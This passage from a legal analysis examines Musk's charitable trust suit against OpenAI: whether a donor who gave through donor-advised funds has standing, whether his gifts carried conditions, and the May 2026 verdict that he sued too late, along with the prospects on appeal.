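In her January order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that OpenAI had extended *Pinkert* "too far". Pinkert was suing his fund over its fees, a side issue. Musk was suing the charity that ended up with the money, for allegedly breaking the terms of his gift, and had no complaint about Vanguard or Fidelity. This difference is real but doesn't clearly favor Musk, since OpenAI had used it to argue that he was one step further from the money.

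The judge also relied on Musk's right to advise the funds, which he had used when he advised them to give to OpenAI. Pinkert, by contrast, had tried to claim a say over money that went to fees, which he had never had. The funds followed Musk's advice, and neither side could name an occasion when a fund or YC.org failed to pass on his money as directed. The judge thought this made it especially clear that he kept his standing.

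This part of her reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Pinkert*. Schwab had also followed Pinkert's advice, and the Ninth Circuit counted that against him because it meant nobody had infringed his right. Vanguard and Fidelity likewise gave Musk everything an advisory right entitled him to. Their compliance is better evidence that Musk was the real source of the gifts and that the intermediaries mostly carried out his wishes.

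Finally, she noted that Beeler had distinguished Pinkert's case from an earlier one, *L.B. Research*, because the earlier case involved a restricted gift and Pinkert's gifts had no restrictions. Musk said his gifts were restricted. OpenAI denied it, but on a motion for summary judgment the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk. The distinction was enough to get him to trial, but it would have failed if the jury had found that he attached no conditions.

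Gonzalez Rogers wrote that ruling the other way would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She could also have made more of the fact that Musk first gave through YC.org because OpenAI told him to. It would be unfair for a charity to choose the route and then argue that the donor lost his rights by using it. That argument doesn't apply to the donor-advised funds, though. According to the order, Musk gave through them once OpenAI had its own tax exemption, when he could have given directly.

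### Can a donor sue at all?

Traditionally, even someone who gives directly to a charity can't sue over how it uses the money. That is the state attorney general's job. Bress explained in his separate opinion in *Pinkert* that once a donor has fully given up the property, its misuse harms the community rather than the donor in particular. He didn't think advisory privileges changed this, since a "mega donor" with a seat on a charity's board could be said to have them too. Musk was in a similar position at OpenAI. But Bress wrote only for himself, and Gonzalez Rogers didn't discuss his opinion.

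A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. Musk asked in California, and the attorney general refused.

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk didn't need permission to sue, because California law had expanded donors' right to do so. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, to sue. The court added in passing that donors who had directed their gifts to particular purposes had an interest too. In *L.B. Research* (2005), a state appeals court let a donor sue after UCLA allegedly failed to appoint anyone qualified to a chair in cardiothoracic surgery that the donor had endowed to support basic research.

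She also cited the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often consult. The 2012 version allows settlors to sue to enforce a charitable trust, which the 1959 version did not.

OpenAI argued that California had never adopted that change. It quoted a passage in *Holt* that requires anyone objecting to the use of trust property to be a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a "reversionary interest", meaning the property could come back to them. Musk had disclaimed any such interest. OpenAI thought the donor in *L.B. Research* had one, because UCLA would lose the money if it broke the terms. The judge replied that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor.

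OpenAI's best case on this point was probably *Patton v. Sherwood*. In that 2007 decision, two years after *L.B. Research*, a California appeals court said that a settlor without a reversionary interest can't enforce a charitable trust independently of the attorney general. Gonzalez Rogers didn't mention the case. She did cite later California decisions in which courts consulted the newer Restatement, but OpenAI pointed out that the main one was about possible beneficiaries, not donors. Her ruling is a reasonable judgment about where California law is heading, but the question was less settled than it appears from her order.

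### Conditions on an unconditional gift

Musk claimed that his conditions bound OpenAI, although his agreements with the intermediaries described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". OpenAI objected that he could not restrict a gift of someone else's money, and that no evidence showed that the actual owners, the funds and YC, had restricted it.

The judge answered the argument that Musk no longer owned or controlled the assets in a few lines, saying, "Maybe so, but the statute addresses this scenario." The statute lets a donor advise a fund, but it doesn't settle whether the donor's conditions can still apply after the fund passes the money to another charity.

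A gift can be unconditional even if the final recipient still owes the donor something. Suppose a donor offers to recommend a $1 million grant from her fund if a museum keeps admission free, and the museum agrees. She never had the power to make the fund pay, and once it has paid, she can't get the money back from it, but the museum has still made her a promise. Beeler made a similar point in *Pinkert*, writing that the result might have been different if Schwab had broken specific promises. She contrasted Pinkert's case with one in which donors accused Fidelity Charitable of breaking its word about how it would sell their stock.

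Of Musk's claims, the charitable trust claim fit least well with the way he had given the money. A trust requires property, and the intermediaries owned the property when it went to OpenAI. A broken promise is more naturally a matter of contract or fraud than of trust law. Musk had abandoned his implied contract claim eight days before OpenAI filed its motion and pursued a related claim for unjust enrichment instead.

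### Did Musk attach any conditions?

The question of whether Musk's gifts created a trust would have come up even if he had written checks directly to OpenAI. Under the Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

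OpenAI answered that the conditions Musk claimed merely repeated its public commitments, which apply to every donor's gift. In its founding certificate, OpenAI committed only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", a weaker commitment than the one Musk described. OpenAI had reported no restricted gifts of this kind in its tax filings and audited accounts, and Musk never objected, although he had access to these documents.

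Law360 reported that in March 2025, when Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring, Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". In January 2026 she found enough of a factual dispute to send the question to trial. She rejected the idea that a gift creates a trust only if its conditions go beyond the charity's existing mission. She noted that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research.

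The trial testimony mostly helped OpenAI, because it made Musk's donation sound a lot like a gift for general purposes. Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of the donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He told the court, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and a review of the corporate charter.

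KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse report that Brockman testified he had never heard Musk attach a condition to any contribution. Brockman was a defendant, so the jury had reason to be wary of him. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, said in video testimony that he hadn't heard of any conditions either, and his account is harder to discount.

Musk testified that the commitment to remain a nonprofit was "the whole basis" for his giving. That may well be true, but a donor's reason for giving does not automatically restrict the gift. Musk's lawyers also showed the jury a September 2017 email in which Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. By then Musk had stopped his $5 million quarterly payments, so the email can't have persuaded him to make those. It could only have affected the rent he kept paying until 2020.

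Musk didn't necessarily need a written contract, because the judge was willing to let a jury infer conditions from emails and founding documents. Still, he would have struggled to prove those conditions.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury never reached this question. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk loses his $134 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict.

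The time limits for suing were two or three years, depending on the claim. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so he couldn't sue over harm he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2022 or August 2021. He testified that Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 hadn't breached the trust, and that the "looting" came with the 2023 Microsoft deal. When asked why he hadn't sued in 2018, he said that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. But Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018.

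The verdict did not depend on how the money reached OpenAI, so it left the January ruling on intermediaries in place. But that ruling is one trial judge's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it. In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, Philanthropy Roundtable complains that the case left donor intent unresolved. The group, which promotes model legislation to give donors standing, still puts Musk's gifts at $44 million.

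Musk dismissed the verdict as "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Ninth Circuit has ruled. On an undated web page, OpenAI describes the verdict as one "the court has affirmed", but this probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers's own decision to adopt it. The rest of the lawsuit may slow an appeal, because federal appeals usually have to wait for a final judgment. In January, nine claims, mostly about antitrust, were still waiting for a second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims.

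If the appeal goes ahead, the Ninth Circuit could reject Musk's charitable trust claim for lack of standing because he gave through other charities, even if it thought he had sued in time. Federal courts have to settle Article III standing before they consider anything else, which is why Smith began with it in *Pinkert*.
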